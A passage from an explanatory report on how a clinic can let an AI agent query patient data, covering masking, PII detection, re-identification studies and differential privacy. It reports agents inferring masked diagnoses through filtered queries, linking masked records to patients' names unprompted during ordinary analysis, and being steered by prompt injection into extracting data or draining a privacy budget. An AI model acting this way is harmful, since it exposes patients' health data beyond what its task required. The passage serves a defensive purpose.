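Sweeney describes a related attack on a table of 12 patients. One 2-anonymous version hides some patients' race and part of their postcode, and another hides some patients' exact birth year and sex. Joining the two versions on the medical problem restores enough detail to make two patients unique, even if the rows are in random order. The same can happen when the table changes between releases, as a clinic's table does whenever a new patient registers.

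Sweeney offers two remedies. The data holder can treat every column it has already released, including the diagnosis, as a quasi-identifier in later releases. In the clinic's data, each combination of half-year and diagnosis would then have to appear three times, and none does. Alternatively, the data holder can base each new release on the earlier one and add only new patients, so that no value becomes more specific.

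A statistical office that publishes a table once a year can check it against past releases by hand, but a clinic that makes several extracts a week for an agent would need software to record what each one contained. The clinic could more easily make one generalized table and take every extract from it, but it would have to decide in advance which details to keep. If the table contains only birth decades, the agent can't plan staffing by half-year.

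### A masked copy or a mask on each query

A clinic that wants a single masked table can use static masking, in which it makes a separate masked copy and gives the agent access only to that copy. With dynamic masking, the agent queries the live database, which masks the values in each result according to the user's permissions.

A masked copy no longer has the original values in the masked columns, so no query can recover them from those columns. But the copy goes out of date. If a patient who registered yesterday caused the reminder job to crash last night, a copy from last week doesn't contain that patient.

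Dynamic masking always works on current data and requires few changes to existing software. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) recommends it especially for databases that AI agents can query. However, it hides only what a query displays. If the clinic masks the diagnosis column, the agent can still run this:

```sql
SELECT name, diagnosis FROM patients
WHERE diagnosis = 'depression';
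```

The database compares the real diagnoses with the filter and returns two rows, Clara Weiss and Emma Novak, each with "xxxx" as the diagnosis. Masking the names too doesn't help, because the agent can filter on a name and a diagnosis together and see whether a row comes back. In an example from Microsoft's *Dynamic data masking*, a filter for salaries between 99,999 and 100,001 returns two employees whose displayed salary is 0. Tripathy's *Dynamic Data Masking* (2026) confirms that this behavior is expected.

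Finding a date or number takes only a few more queries. There are about 39,000 possible birth dates since 1920, and each query can test whether Clara's falls in the earlier or later half of those that remain, so sixteen queries are enough to find the exact day. A person might not bother, but an agent can run sixteen queries in seconds, and it might do so if it is following an attacker's hidden instructions or trying to get around an obstacle.

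Microsoft's *Implement Dynamic Data Masking* therefore advises database owners to limit users' ability to run unplanned queries. But people usually give an agent access to a database so that it can write such queries. A restricted view is safer in this respect because the agent can't filter on a column that the view leaves out.

Dynamic masking can also cause an agent to make mistakes. By default, Microsoft's database shows every masked date as 1 January 1900, and an agent that doesn't know about the mask might report that date as the bug. Newer versions can mask only the year, which leaves the month and day that the reminder bug depends on. Comparing masked columns across two database servers gives wrong results. An agent with write permission can also change the real value behind a mask, so if it reads "xxx-xxxx" and saves the row again, it could overwrite a patient's phone number.

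Masking does not apply to accounts with administrator rights, and Tripathy warns that backups and exported files may also contain the real values. The agent's account should therefore have neither administrator rights nor access to the backups.

### Free text and logs

All of these methods require the clinic to know where its personal data is. In a table, column names such as "phone" show where it is, but personal data can also appear in free text. A doctor's note might read "her sister Clara, who teaches at the village school, drove her home," and a log might contain "cannot create date 2026-02-29 for Clara Weiss." Software has to find the personal data in such text before masking it.

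Recall is the share of the personal data that a detector finds, and precision is the share of what it flags that is personal data. Low recall leaves personal data exposed, and low precision removes harmless text that the agent may need.

The best results come from medical notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) tested a combination of a language model running on the user's own hardware, search rules, and a detector trained on clinical text. The combination found 98.9% of identifiers in nursing notes and 95.3% in hospital discharge summaries. At that setting, only about 54% of what it flagged in the nursing notes was an identifier. A more selective setting raised that share to 83.2% but found 96.5% of the identifiers. Even at 98.9%, about 11 of every 1,000 identifiers would remain in the notes.

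Quasi-identifiers are harder to find than names. *Morpheus* (2026), a system for Greek medical text, removed 93.4% of them, leaving 196 of 2,977 in place. Some published removal rates may also be too high because the reference labels they are measured against are incomplete. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports health identifiers that both the detection systems and the reference labels had missed.

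Outside medicine, results depend heavily on the kind of data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four widely used detectors on scanned documents. Presidio, an open-source tool, found 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's service 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's 70%. The researchers recorded eleven kinds of sensitive data, seven of which none of the four could detect. On the multilingual benchmark in *REDACT* (2026), Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It found 2% of items that the text mentioned only in part. A rule can match a Social Security number because it has a fixed pattern, which a remark about someone's illness lacks. The clinic should test a detector on its own notes and logs before relying on it.

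Detectors can also flag ordinary numbers as personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio on tutoring conversations full of arithmetic, and about three quarters of what it flagged was not personal data. Telling a language model about the mathematical context cut false alarms by as much as 90%, and the model still found about as much personal data. Logs are also full of numbers, such as error codes, times and row counts, and a detector that mistakes them for identifiers could delete what the agent needs to find a fault.

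Most organizations use hand-written search patterns to remove sensitive data from their logs, according to *SDLog* (2025). A pattern for phone numbers would match 555-0119 but might miss 5550119, and it would never match a name. A pattern that removes dates would also remove the clue to the clinic's bug.

Personal data can also be hard to find in databases. *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (2026) describes a language model that searches phone app databases for personal data. The model found 96.1% of the phone numbers but only 86.7% of the email addresses. The clinic might have the same problem if a receptionist has typed a patient's new phone number in a column called "comments."

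The clinic can avoid part of the detection problem by changing what its software logs. If the reminder job logged "cannot create date 2026-02-29 for P-7731," the agent would get the clue without Clara's name, though her rare birthday could still identify her.

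## Can people be identified from masked records, and do agents make it easier?

Masking removes names from a record but leaves other facts about a real person. Re-identification means linking such a record to the person it describes, usually through a second source that lists some of the same facts with a name. Researchers have done this for decades with purpose-built programs and a lot of manual work. An agent can now do much of that work from a plain-language request, even on free text, for a few dollars per person.

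### Linking records before agents

In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, who later proposed k-anonymity, found the governor of Massachusetts in a medical insurance dataset that contained no names. She linked the dataset to a voter register by date of birth, sex and postcode, according to the review *Anonymization*. The register for the city of Cambridge cost her $20 and covered 54,805 voters. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000), she estimated from census data that these three facts single out 87% of the US population. The share fell to 53% when she used town instead of postcode, and to 18% when she used county.

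Later estimates were lower than Sweeney's original 87%. Barth-Jones (2020), a critic of alarm about re-identification, lists 63% from another researcher and 28% from Sweeney herself. Using less precise dates also makes people much harder to single out. Birth year, sex and postcode single out only 0.42% of people in the Texas voter file, according to Election Updates, a blog on election research.

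Sweeney's attack used a few columns that an outsider could look up. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that almost any column can help identify someone. Netflix had published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a competition. The researchers' program checked every record against the little that an attacker might know about a subscriber, and gave more weight to rarely rated films. It reported a match only if the best record scored clearly higher than the second best.

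Eight film ratings with approximate dates were enough to single out 99% of records in the Netflix data, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough. An attacker could learn that much by chatting with a colleague. The researchers also compared a few dozen public IMDb profiles with the Netflix data and found two very strong matches, which they presented as a proof of concept.

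The clinic's patient table resembles Sweeney's data because it has a birth date and a postcode for each person. An appointments table that gives each patient a consistent token is more like the Netflix data, because each visit adds another date that somebody might know.

### What agents can do

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated the Netflix attack with general-purpose agents. They drew 1,000 subscribers at random and took a few ratings from one of them. They then changed about half of those ratings by a star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The agent had to identify which of the 1,000 subscribers the ratings came from, without web access. They ran the test three times.

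With only two ratings, GPT-5 identified 79.2% of subscribers. The classical program identified 56.0%, or 60.2% when its date tolerance matched the three weeks of error. Claude 4.5 identified 53.3%, though its results varied widely between runs. With four or more ratings, all three identified over 90%. So the agents' main advantage on this task was that they needed only general instructions, while the classical attack needed an expert to design and tune it.

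Agents make a larger difference with free text, which the older programs couldn't use directly. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 scientists who mentioned published work, and an agent with web search linked six of them to specific publications. Some were single-author theses, which identified the scientist. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

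In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used an agent to try to identify 33 of the same scientists. The agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so both studies relied on human judgment to confirm matches. The six matches in the other study are 5% of the 125 scientists, and the nine in this one are 7%.

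Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on Hacker News users whose identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each user's posts. It correctly identified 226 of 338 people, named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the rest. This cost $1 to $4 per person. In a larger test, a sequence of language models searched 89,000 forum accounts for the one that belonged to a given LinkedIn profile. It found about 55% of the matching accounts when set so that nine out of ten of its matches were correct. At the same precision, an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

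As the researchers point out, people who link their accounts probably take less care to stay anonymous than others, so the success rates would likely be lower for the average user. The rates also depend on how much the two sources share. When the models compared only comments about films, they matched 3.1% of Reddit users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

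Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, got around the missing list of names by generating 822 synthetic interview transcripts from public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, leaving out direct identifiers. They then tested 15 combinations of model and settings on naming each person, and the best five succeeded in 47% to 48% of cases. For the six strongest combinations with web search, only 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, but 89% to 97% were correct among those the model had rated as highly certain. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking any names. The people in this test all had a public presence online, so the results don't give a rate for the general population. When the researchers searched all 1,250 real Anthropic interviews, they verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

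### When a working agent infers a name by itself

Most of these experiments involved deliberate attempts to identify people. A clinic's own agent usually has other work, but it may still link a masked record to a name while doing it. Suppose the agent has a table of visits that lists patients by tokens such as P-7731, and can also read the reception calendar, which has names. A manager asks whether patients with depression miss more appointments. If the agent matches the two sources by date and time, Clara Weiss's name ends up next to her diagnosis in its context, although the manager never asked about her.

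Ko and colleagues tested for this with 60 pairs of synthetic ten-row tables. Exactly one person appeared in both tables of each pair. Each task had three versions. In one, the user asked a question about the data, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In the other two, the user asked the agent to find anyone who appeared in both tables, or to find a given customer. Each cell below shows the share of cases in which the agent identified the right person, first without a privacy instruction and then with one.

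| Model | Ordinary analysis | Find anyone in both tables | Find a given customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77%, then 7% | 92%, then 7% | 98%, then 3% |
| GPT-5 | 13%, then 0% | 85%, then 0% | 85%, then 2% |
| o4-mini | 40%, then 5% | 48%, then 7% | 72%, then 20% |

This behavior depends heavily on the model, as the first column shows. GPT-5 rarely made the link unprompted, yet it completed 87% of the ordinary tasks. The test made links easy to find because the tables were tiny, every task required both tables, and there was always one person to find. In a real table with thousands of similar customers, many matches would be ambiguous.

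The privacy instruction worked much better here than the instructions to collect less data did in the study by Biéchy and colleagues. In ordinary tasks, it reduced completion by only five to ten percentage points. But when the user asked for a specific customer, Claude 4.5's completion rate fell from 99% to 45%. Such a request can be legitimate, for example in a fraud investigation.

An agent that withholds a name may still have found it. Wen and Li told their agents not to identify anyone, then read the record of each search. In 37% of the cases where the agent withheld the name, the name had appeared in its search results. In the clinic, that name would be in the agent's context and probably in its logs. A web search also sends the patient's details to the search company. The clinic should check what its agent retrieves as well as what it answers, and avoid giving it both a masked table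 and a source that lists names with the same dates.

### When an outsider obtains the masked view

An outsider might get the clinic's masked view from a leaked log or through prompt injection. The clinic's instructions to its own agent then offer no protection, because the outsider can use any model and search the web freely. The patients' only protection is what the clinic removed from the view.

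Removing names alone is weak protection for free text. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask names and similar terms in 143 of their transcripts, choosing ones where at least one model had already identified the person. The models' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, but at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the transcripts. The models mostly relied on ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span. A doctor's note about a patient whose sister "teaches at the village school" contains the same kind of clue.

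Two stronger methods cut the attacks' average success rate to about 35%. One removed the passages that earlier attacks had relied on. The other replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, although some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors. False facts could also mislead an agent that has to work with the text.

Ko and colleagues obtained similar results with records that people leave when they use software. An agent with web access examined 40 search histories from logs that AOL published in 2006 and identified ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so a quarter is not a typical rate. The agent also identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations, which came from at most 12 people and resemble the logs a company keeps of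 its own agent's work.

An outsider can also do harm by identifying the wrong person. When Wen and Li's agents had retrieved the right name but did not choose it, they named a specific other person in 82% of cases. If someone links a diagnosis of depression to the wrong woman, the leak harms her even though the record is not about her.

### When an insider uses the agent

An employee or contractor may be allowed to query the masked view but not to see the names. They often know things that outsiders can't look up, including who is a patient.

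Attacks can succeed far more often when the attacker knows that the target is in the data. *Quantifying the effects of pseudonymisation on epidemiological research reliability* simulated attacks on real hospital records of 1.9 million patients, and on smaller extracts for studies of particular diseases. On the full dataset, the median success rate was 86%, whether or not the data had been pseudonymized. On the extracts, it was 0.9% when the attacker was looking for a random patient, who was probably not in the extract, but 99% when the attacker knew that the patient was in it.

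A small extract therefore protects the clinic's patients well against strangers but poorly against a colleague who knows that Clara Weiss is in it. The colleague could ask the agent which row belongs to a woman in her thirties who came in on three particular Tuesdays. The agents of Ko and colleagues fulfilled similar requests, to find a given customer, in 72% to 98% of cases when they had no privacy instruction.

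The clinic has more control over an insider than over an outsider. It can instruct the agent to refuse such requests, record who makes them, and block the agent's access to other data sources. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that the academic literature describes no further re-identification methods for settings where the host prevents links to other data and admits only approved researchers. This is somewhat reassuring, but few people may have looked for such methods, and access controls can't stop insiders from typing what they already know into a prompt.

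### From film ratings and interviews to business tables

How far these results apply to a company's tables depends mainly on how much each record contains. The average Netflix subscriber in the published data had 213 ratings, each with a date. Bank transactions, purchases, logins and clinic visits also build up into long individual histories, so the Netflix results suggest a similar risk for them. An agent has far less to compare in a table with only a birth decade, a shortened postcode and a diagnosis.

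The interviews also differ from business tables because the same facts may be on the web with a name attached. A scientist who describes a research project, for example, may have published a paper about it. No public website lists the clinic's appointments. For many business records, the version with names is more likely to be inside the company, in a calendar, a mailbox or a customer database, and a company's agent may have access to all three.

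Web access therefore matters most when the person has left public traces. When Wen and Li ran some models without search, three models with downloadable weights still identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. With search, two of those three identified at least 47% and were among the five best models. Once the right name appeared in a search result, the agents identified the person in 91% of cases. Blocking the web would remove an important source, but the Netflix and small-table experiments succeeded without web access because the researchers supplied the second source themselves. A model is also less likely to have learned about an ordinary patient in training than about someone who has given public interviews.

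None of these studies tested an agent on a company's real tables. The small synthetic tables are most like them in format but were unrealistically simple. The hospital records have the most similar content, but that study simulated its attackers.

### Does careful de-identification hold up?

Defenders of de-identification argue that most famous attacks succeeded because the data was badly prepared. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 attacks that had identified people or matched their records. The attackers re-identified 26% of records on average (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%). Only two of the 14 attacks used data that had been de-identified to an accepted standard. One of those two, on health data, re-identified two of 15,000 records (0.013%).

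That health dataset followed Safe Harbor, a rule under the US health privacy law HIPAA. The rule requires removing 18 kinds of identifiers, reducing dates to the year, and generally shortening postcodes to three digits. Clara Weiss's row would show only the year 1996 and the postcode digits 402. The data in the governor's case and the Netflix data contained exact dates, so neither would have met the rule.

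The review concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether the standards work, and that unpublished attacks could change the average. A later correction added that El Emam had founded Privacy Analytics, a company in this field.

Barth-Jones (2015) adds that researchers often confuse being unique in a dataset, being unique in the population, and being identifiable. Clara Weiss is the only patient in the clinic's table with her birth date and postcode. Someone who isn't a patient may share both, and an attacker still needs a source that links that birth date and postcode to a name.

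Narayanan and Felten (2014), in *No silver bullet*, object that estimates of risk depend on arbitrary assumptions about what an attacker knows. Critics had cited the two IMDb matches as a success rate of two in 480,189, although the researchers had tried to match only a few dozen people. Narayanan and Felten add that spouses, neighbors and colleagues know far more than any public register contains. Their main example is a set of insurance claims that El Emam's team prepared for the Heritage Health Prize competition. The team estimated the risk at 0.84%. Narayanan, whom the organizers had hired to test the data, assumed that an attacker would know the year of each medical visit and calculated a risk of up to 12.5%.

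El Emam and Arbuckle reply in *De-Identification* that the higher figure also requires an attacker to know seven of a patient's diagnosis codes, which most patients don't know themselves. They stress that Narayanan's test identified nobody and that everyone who received the data had to accept terms of use. Both sides have a point about the clinic, since a stranger is unlikely to know seven of Clara's diagnoses, but someone in the clinic's billing office might.

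Later experiments found higher risks than 0.013% in data that met the Safe Harbor standard. In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues matched names from newspaper stories to state hospital records. They linked 28.3% of the names in Maine and 34% in Vermont to a single hospital stay each. After redaction to the Safe Harbor standard, the rates were still 3.2% and 10.6%. These rates cover only people named in newspaper stories, and most patients never appear in one.

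In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues (2017) had one team try to re-identify people in data from an environmental health study and a separate team score the attempts. The first team correctly re-identified about 25% of the records in a subset. Both studies suggest that the Safe Harbor standard greatly reduces the risk for most people but leaves some exposed, especially those who can be looked up in detail in other sources.

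The agent studies of 2026 don't settle this debate, because they mostly used interviews, posts and film ratings that nobody had prepared to such a standard. But they weaken one of the defenders' arguments. El Emam and colleagues note the common assumption that a low chance of success deters attackers. That was plausible when an attempt took an expert several days, but at a few dollars per person, an attacker can try every record and keep the few confident matches.

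The risk also grows after data is published. Narayanan, Huey and Felten (2015), in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy*, warn that nobody can take published data back, while methods improve and more datasets become available to compare it with. On the same 143 transcripts, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified up to 95%.

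A clinic can use the same kind of agent to test a masked view before handing it over. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a method for clinical summaries that uses a language model to simulate an attacker, extracting clues and ranking possible patients. For each summary, the method produces a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist is too short, the provider redacts more or withholds the summary. The paper mentions a risk threshold of 0.09 from Ontario's privacy commissioner. At that threshold, a patient would have to be indistinguishable from at least 11 others, so the clinic's groups of three would not pass. The clinic should also give the simulated attacker what a colleague or neighbor would know, since a test that simulates a stranger is a poor measure of the risk from people who know the patient.

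## What does differential privacy guarantee when an agent asks many questions?

An organization can withhold its records and let an agent ask only for statistics, such as the number of patients with depression. But an agent that gets enough exact statistics can combine them to work out individual records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of the answers. A database usually enforces this limit by adding random noise to its answers, and the more questions an agent asks, the more noise each answer needs.

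### Rebuilding records from counts

Suppose the clinic refuses to count any group of fewer than three patients. The agent can still ask how many patients have depression in these groups:

| Group | Members | Patients with depression |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the 1990s | Ana, Ben, Clara | 1 |
| Birthday from January to June | Clara, Daniel, Farid | 1 |
| Born in the 1990s or birthday from January to June | Ana, Ben, Clara, Daniel, Farid | 1 |

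The 1990s group and the January to June group each contain one patient with depression, and the two groups combined contain only one. That patient must be in both groups. Clara Weiss is the only patient in both, so she must have depression.

In 2003 Dinur and Nissim proved that such attacks work on a large scale even if every answer is slightly wrong. Suppose each of n people has a secret yes-or-no attribute, such as whether they have depression, and an attacker asks for counts over random groups of people. If every answer is off by much less than √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the secrets by searching for a table of yes-or-no values that fits the answers. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than n. For 10,000 patients √n is 100, so errors of two or three patients per answer would protect almost nobody from an agent that can keep asking.

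### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tested this on real statistics in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. The US Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, many about single blocks, which can have just one resident. Before compiling the statistics, it had swapped some households' records between places. It considered individual records risky, so it released only a 10% sample of them and located people only within areas of at least 100,000 inhabitants. It did not apply these restrictions to the statistics.

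The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild records that gave each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker can prove from the published tables alone that the rebuilt records exactly match the bureau's swapped file when ages are grouped into 38 ranges.

A rebuilt record identifies someone only once an attacker links it to a name. The bureau estimated that, in the worst case, an attacker who already had accurate names and addresses could correctly re-identify 58% of the population, according to *Shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021). *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes a simulation by two critics, Ruggles and Van Riper, in which random records drawn from national statistics were roughly as effective as the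 bureau's reconstruction.

This objection is strong for people who resemble their neighbors, because the most common answer on a block is usually right for them, but it is weaker for everyone else. Abowd and colleagues looked at 3.4 million people in exactly rebuilt blocks whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination on their block. The attack inferred their census responses with 95% accuracy, while guessing the most common combination would have been wrong for all of them.

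The bureau used differential privacy for the detailed tables of the 2020 census, but political opposition continued. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned added noise from everything the bureau publishes. The order makes coarser statistics the preferred alternative and allows the bureau to suppress figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson said that noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, expects a drastic loss of detail. The order doesn't mention reconstruction. Coarser groups make reconstruction harder, but the overlap between the clinic's three coarse groups still exposed Clara.

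### The definition

Let M be a program that answers questions about a dataset with some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, D could be the clinic's table and D′ the same table with Clara's diagnosis changed to asthma. If δ is zero, no answer can be more than e^ε times as likely under one table as under the other. That factor is about 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.7 for ε = 1 and 22,000 for ε = 10.

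The factor also limits what an observer can learn. Suppose a neighbor knows the rest of the table and thinks there is a 10% chance that Clara has depression and a 90% chance that she has asthma. Answers with a total ε of 1 can raise the 10% estimate to at most 23%. With a total ε of 10, they could raise it to more than 99.9%.

The δ allows for rare failures. A program that publishes each patient's full record with probability δ, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With 10,000 patients and a δ of 1 in 10,000, this program would expose one patient's record on average. The clinic should therefore choose a much smaller δ, such as 1 in 1,000,000.

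Differential privacy doesn't prevent people from learning general facts. If the clinic's statistics show that depression is common among patients in their thirties, the neighbor may suspect that Clara has it. But the neighbor would reach almost the same conclusion if the clinic had replaced Clara's record with someone else's.

### How much noise a count needs

The standard method for numeric answers is the Laplace mechanism. It depends on the sensitivity of a question, Δ, the most that the exact answer can change when one person's record changes. A count has a sensitivity of 1. The sensitivity of a sum of medical bills is the largest bill possible, so the database has to cap the bills before adding them.

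The mechanism draws a random number x with probability density (ε/2Δ) · e^(−ε|x|/Δ) and adds it to the exact answer. If one person's record shifts the exact answer by Δ, the density at any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 · Δ/ε.

Suppose the clinic has grown to 10,000 patients. A leap day comes once in 1,461 days, so about seven patients were born on 29 February. If the agent asks for this count at ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 95% of answers are within three of the true count. The agent learns that the clinic has a handful of such patients, which is enough to consider leap days a serious possible cause of the crash.

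Now suppose the agent has 100 questions and the same total of ε = 1. If it divides this evenly, each question gets ε = 0.01 and the standard deviation of the noise rises to about 141. The answer for 29 February might be 150 or −90, so the agent can't use it to estimate the size of a group of seven.

The clinic might try to avoid this by limiting the ε of each question, say to 0.1, without counting the questions. One answer then has noise of about 14, which hides the seven patients well. But if the agent asks 400 times and gets fresh noise each time, the errors mostly cancel out. The average of the answers has an error of only 14.1/√400, or about 0.7, so it is more accurate than the single answer at ε = 1. The total ε is now 40, and since e^40 is about 2 × 10^17, the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

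### Adding up the privacy loss

Under basic composition, if several programs answer questions about the same people, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. The privacy budget is the total ε that the data holder allows.

Simple addition assumes that every answer gives away as much as it possibly can, and always in the same direction. In fact some noisy answers point toward the wrong dataset, so the losses partly cancel. Advanced composition uses this. For k answers with the same ε, and a small additional failure probability δ, the total is at most:

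ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1)

With δ at one in a million, the 400 answers at ε = 0.1 have a total ε of about 14.7 instead of 40, which is a large improvement but still a weak guarantee. The advanced formula doesn't help when there are few questions. Ten answers at ε = 0.1 total 1.0 by simple addition and almost 1.8 by the advanced formula, so the data holder can use the lower figure.

Newer accounting methods give tighter bounds on the total privacy loss. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains the variants relevant to the 2020 census, including zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits normally distributed noise. The table shows how much the choice of method matters for 100 counts with a total ε of 1.

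| Accounting method | Standard deviation of the noise in each count |
|---|---|
| Basic composition, Laplace noise | 141 |
| Advanced composition, Laplace noise, δ of one in a million | 77 |
| Zero-concentrated accounting, normal noise, δ of one in a million | 54 |

None of these would reveal a group of seven. The agent would get much more accurate answers by planning its questions together. If it asks for the number of patients born on each of the 366 days of the year in a single request, changing one patient's birthday lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so the whole list has a sensitivity of 2. At ε = 1, each count has noise of about 2.8, compared with 518 if the agent asked for the counts separately and divided the budget evenly.

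An agent rarely knows all its questions in advance, because each answer influences the next question. Both composition rules still hold if the data holder fixes the ε of every question and the maximum number of questions beforehand. If the agent instead chooses each ε as it goes, the database can keep a running sum of the ε values and refuse any question that would exceed the budget. The simple sum remains valid in this case, but the advanced formula must be modified.

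### Who keeps the ledger

Lahjouji and Colaco list budget accounting over an agent's whole session, instead of per query, as an open problem. Even a per-session budget wouldn't limit a patient's total privacy loss, which adds up across sessions. If the clinic runs 20 agents in parallel and gives each a budget of ε = 1, someone can pool the answers, so the total for each patient is ε = 20. Renewing the budget every morning also raises the total over time, since Clara's record is in the table every day.

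Retries can also use up the privacy budget unnoticed, because every rewritten query that gets a new noisy answer takes some of it. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make an agent waste the entire budget, leaving none for legitimate work.

Agents can use less of the privacy budget by reusing saved answers. Further computation on a differentially private answer adds nothing to the privacy loss as long as it doesn't go back to the data, a property known as post-processing. If an agent saves the noisy count of patients born on 29 February, other agents can reuse it without using more of the budget. The database can also store its answers and return the same one when a question is repeated. It won't always detect a repeat, because an agent can ask for the same number in different ways, for instance by subtracting everyone born on another day from the total. Unless the database can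 determine that a question is a repeat, it has to count the question against the budget.

The clinic should therefore have the software that answers queries keep one ledger for each dataset, covering all agents, users and sessions. An agent can't keep its own ledger reliably, because an attacker who controls the agent could leave out entries.

Queries must also go through this software, and the agent must have no way around the noise. Suppose an agent writes a query that divides by zero only if Clara has depression. The error message then reveals her diagnosis, however much noise the database adds to its results. The time a query takes can reveal facts in the same way.

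### Drawing the noise once

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that holds one patient's measurements and sends noisy versions to an outside medical service. The service needs the measurements to calculate a health index, but it may also try to reconstruct the true values by asking repeatedly, or by asking for related values such as height, weight and the body mass index calculated from them.

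RootGuard adds noise to each original measurement once and stores the result. It then calculates everything else from the stored values, so further questions reveal nothing new. In a simulated attack at ε = 0.1 with fresh noise in every answer, the attacker's average error fell from 10.2% after one query to 3.2% after 16. With stored values and the privacy budget split evenly between measurements, the error stayed at 13.2%.

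The researchers also ran 21,600 sessions with an agent based on GPT-5.4 nano, covering eight medical formulas, 100 patients per formula, three methods, three session lengths and three values of ε. At ε = 0.1 and the middle session length, the health index had an average error of 22.2% with fresh noise and 7.6% with RootGuard. Errors in the resulting risk class fell from 19.2% to 7.3%. RootGuard is more accurate because it divides the budget for the whole session among a few measurements and gives more to those that affect the formula most.

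RootGuard uses metric differential privacy, whose guarantee is weaker for values that are further apart. The researchers divided each measurement's range into 1,000 steps and applied ε to each step. At ε = 0.1, a given noisy answer can be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely under one reading as under another a tenth of the range away. The service can therefore still tell a high reading from a low one. These values of ε aren't comparable with those for the clinic's counts. RootGuard also protects one person's measurements, not a table of many patients, but storing the noisy answer helps in both settings.

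### A budget for an agent's memory

An agent can gradually reveal a fact from its memory, even if no single answer contains it. *DP-MemView* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a meal-planning app that asks a user's personal agent for advice. If the agent keeps recommending meals that are good for blood sugar, the app can eventually infer that the user has diabetes.

DP-MemView keeps the raw memories away from the model that writes the answers. For each question, trusted software works as follows:

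1. It finds the relevant memories and every protected attribute, such as diabetes or debt, that they might reveal.
2. It checks whether each of these attributes has enough budget left.
3. If so, it scores a fixed list of general instructions, such as "give blood-sugar-conscious advice", and picks one at random, favoring those with high scores. It charges the cost to every affected attribute.
4. If any attribute has too little budget left, it uses a fixed generic instruction at no cost.

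The researchers built 320 synthetic pairs of memories that differed only in whether they implied a protected attribute, plus 80 pairs based on public texts. They trained classifiers to tell from a conversation which memory of a pair the agent had. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. After 16 questions on the synthetic pairs, the classifiers scored 0.84 to 0.94 when the models had the raw memories, but only 0.46 to 0.54 with DP-MemView and a budget of ε = 2 per attribute. Answers with DP-MemView used relevant personal facts about as well as answers based on raw memories.

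Removing individual safeguards caused the accounting to fail. When the software charged for only one of several affected attributes, it recorded a privacy loss of 2.0 when the true loss was 4.0. Without a cap, the loss reached 5.33 after 16 questions. Always picking the highest-scoring instruction instead of a random one removed the guarantee entirely. Revealing the top score let a classifier reach 0.976, even though the random choice still worked correctly.

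The models in these tests had only seven to nine billion parameters, and most of the memories were synthetic. The guarantee also depends on someone correctly listing every memory that could reveal an attribute. If a note about insulin is missing from the diabetes group, the ledger won't count the privacy loss from it.

### Does a model's own randomness protect the data?

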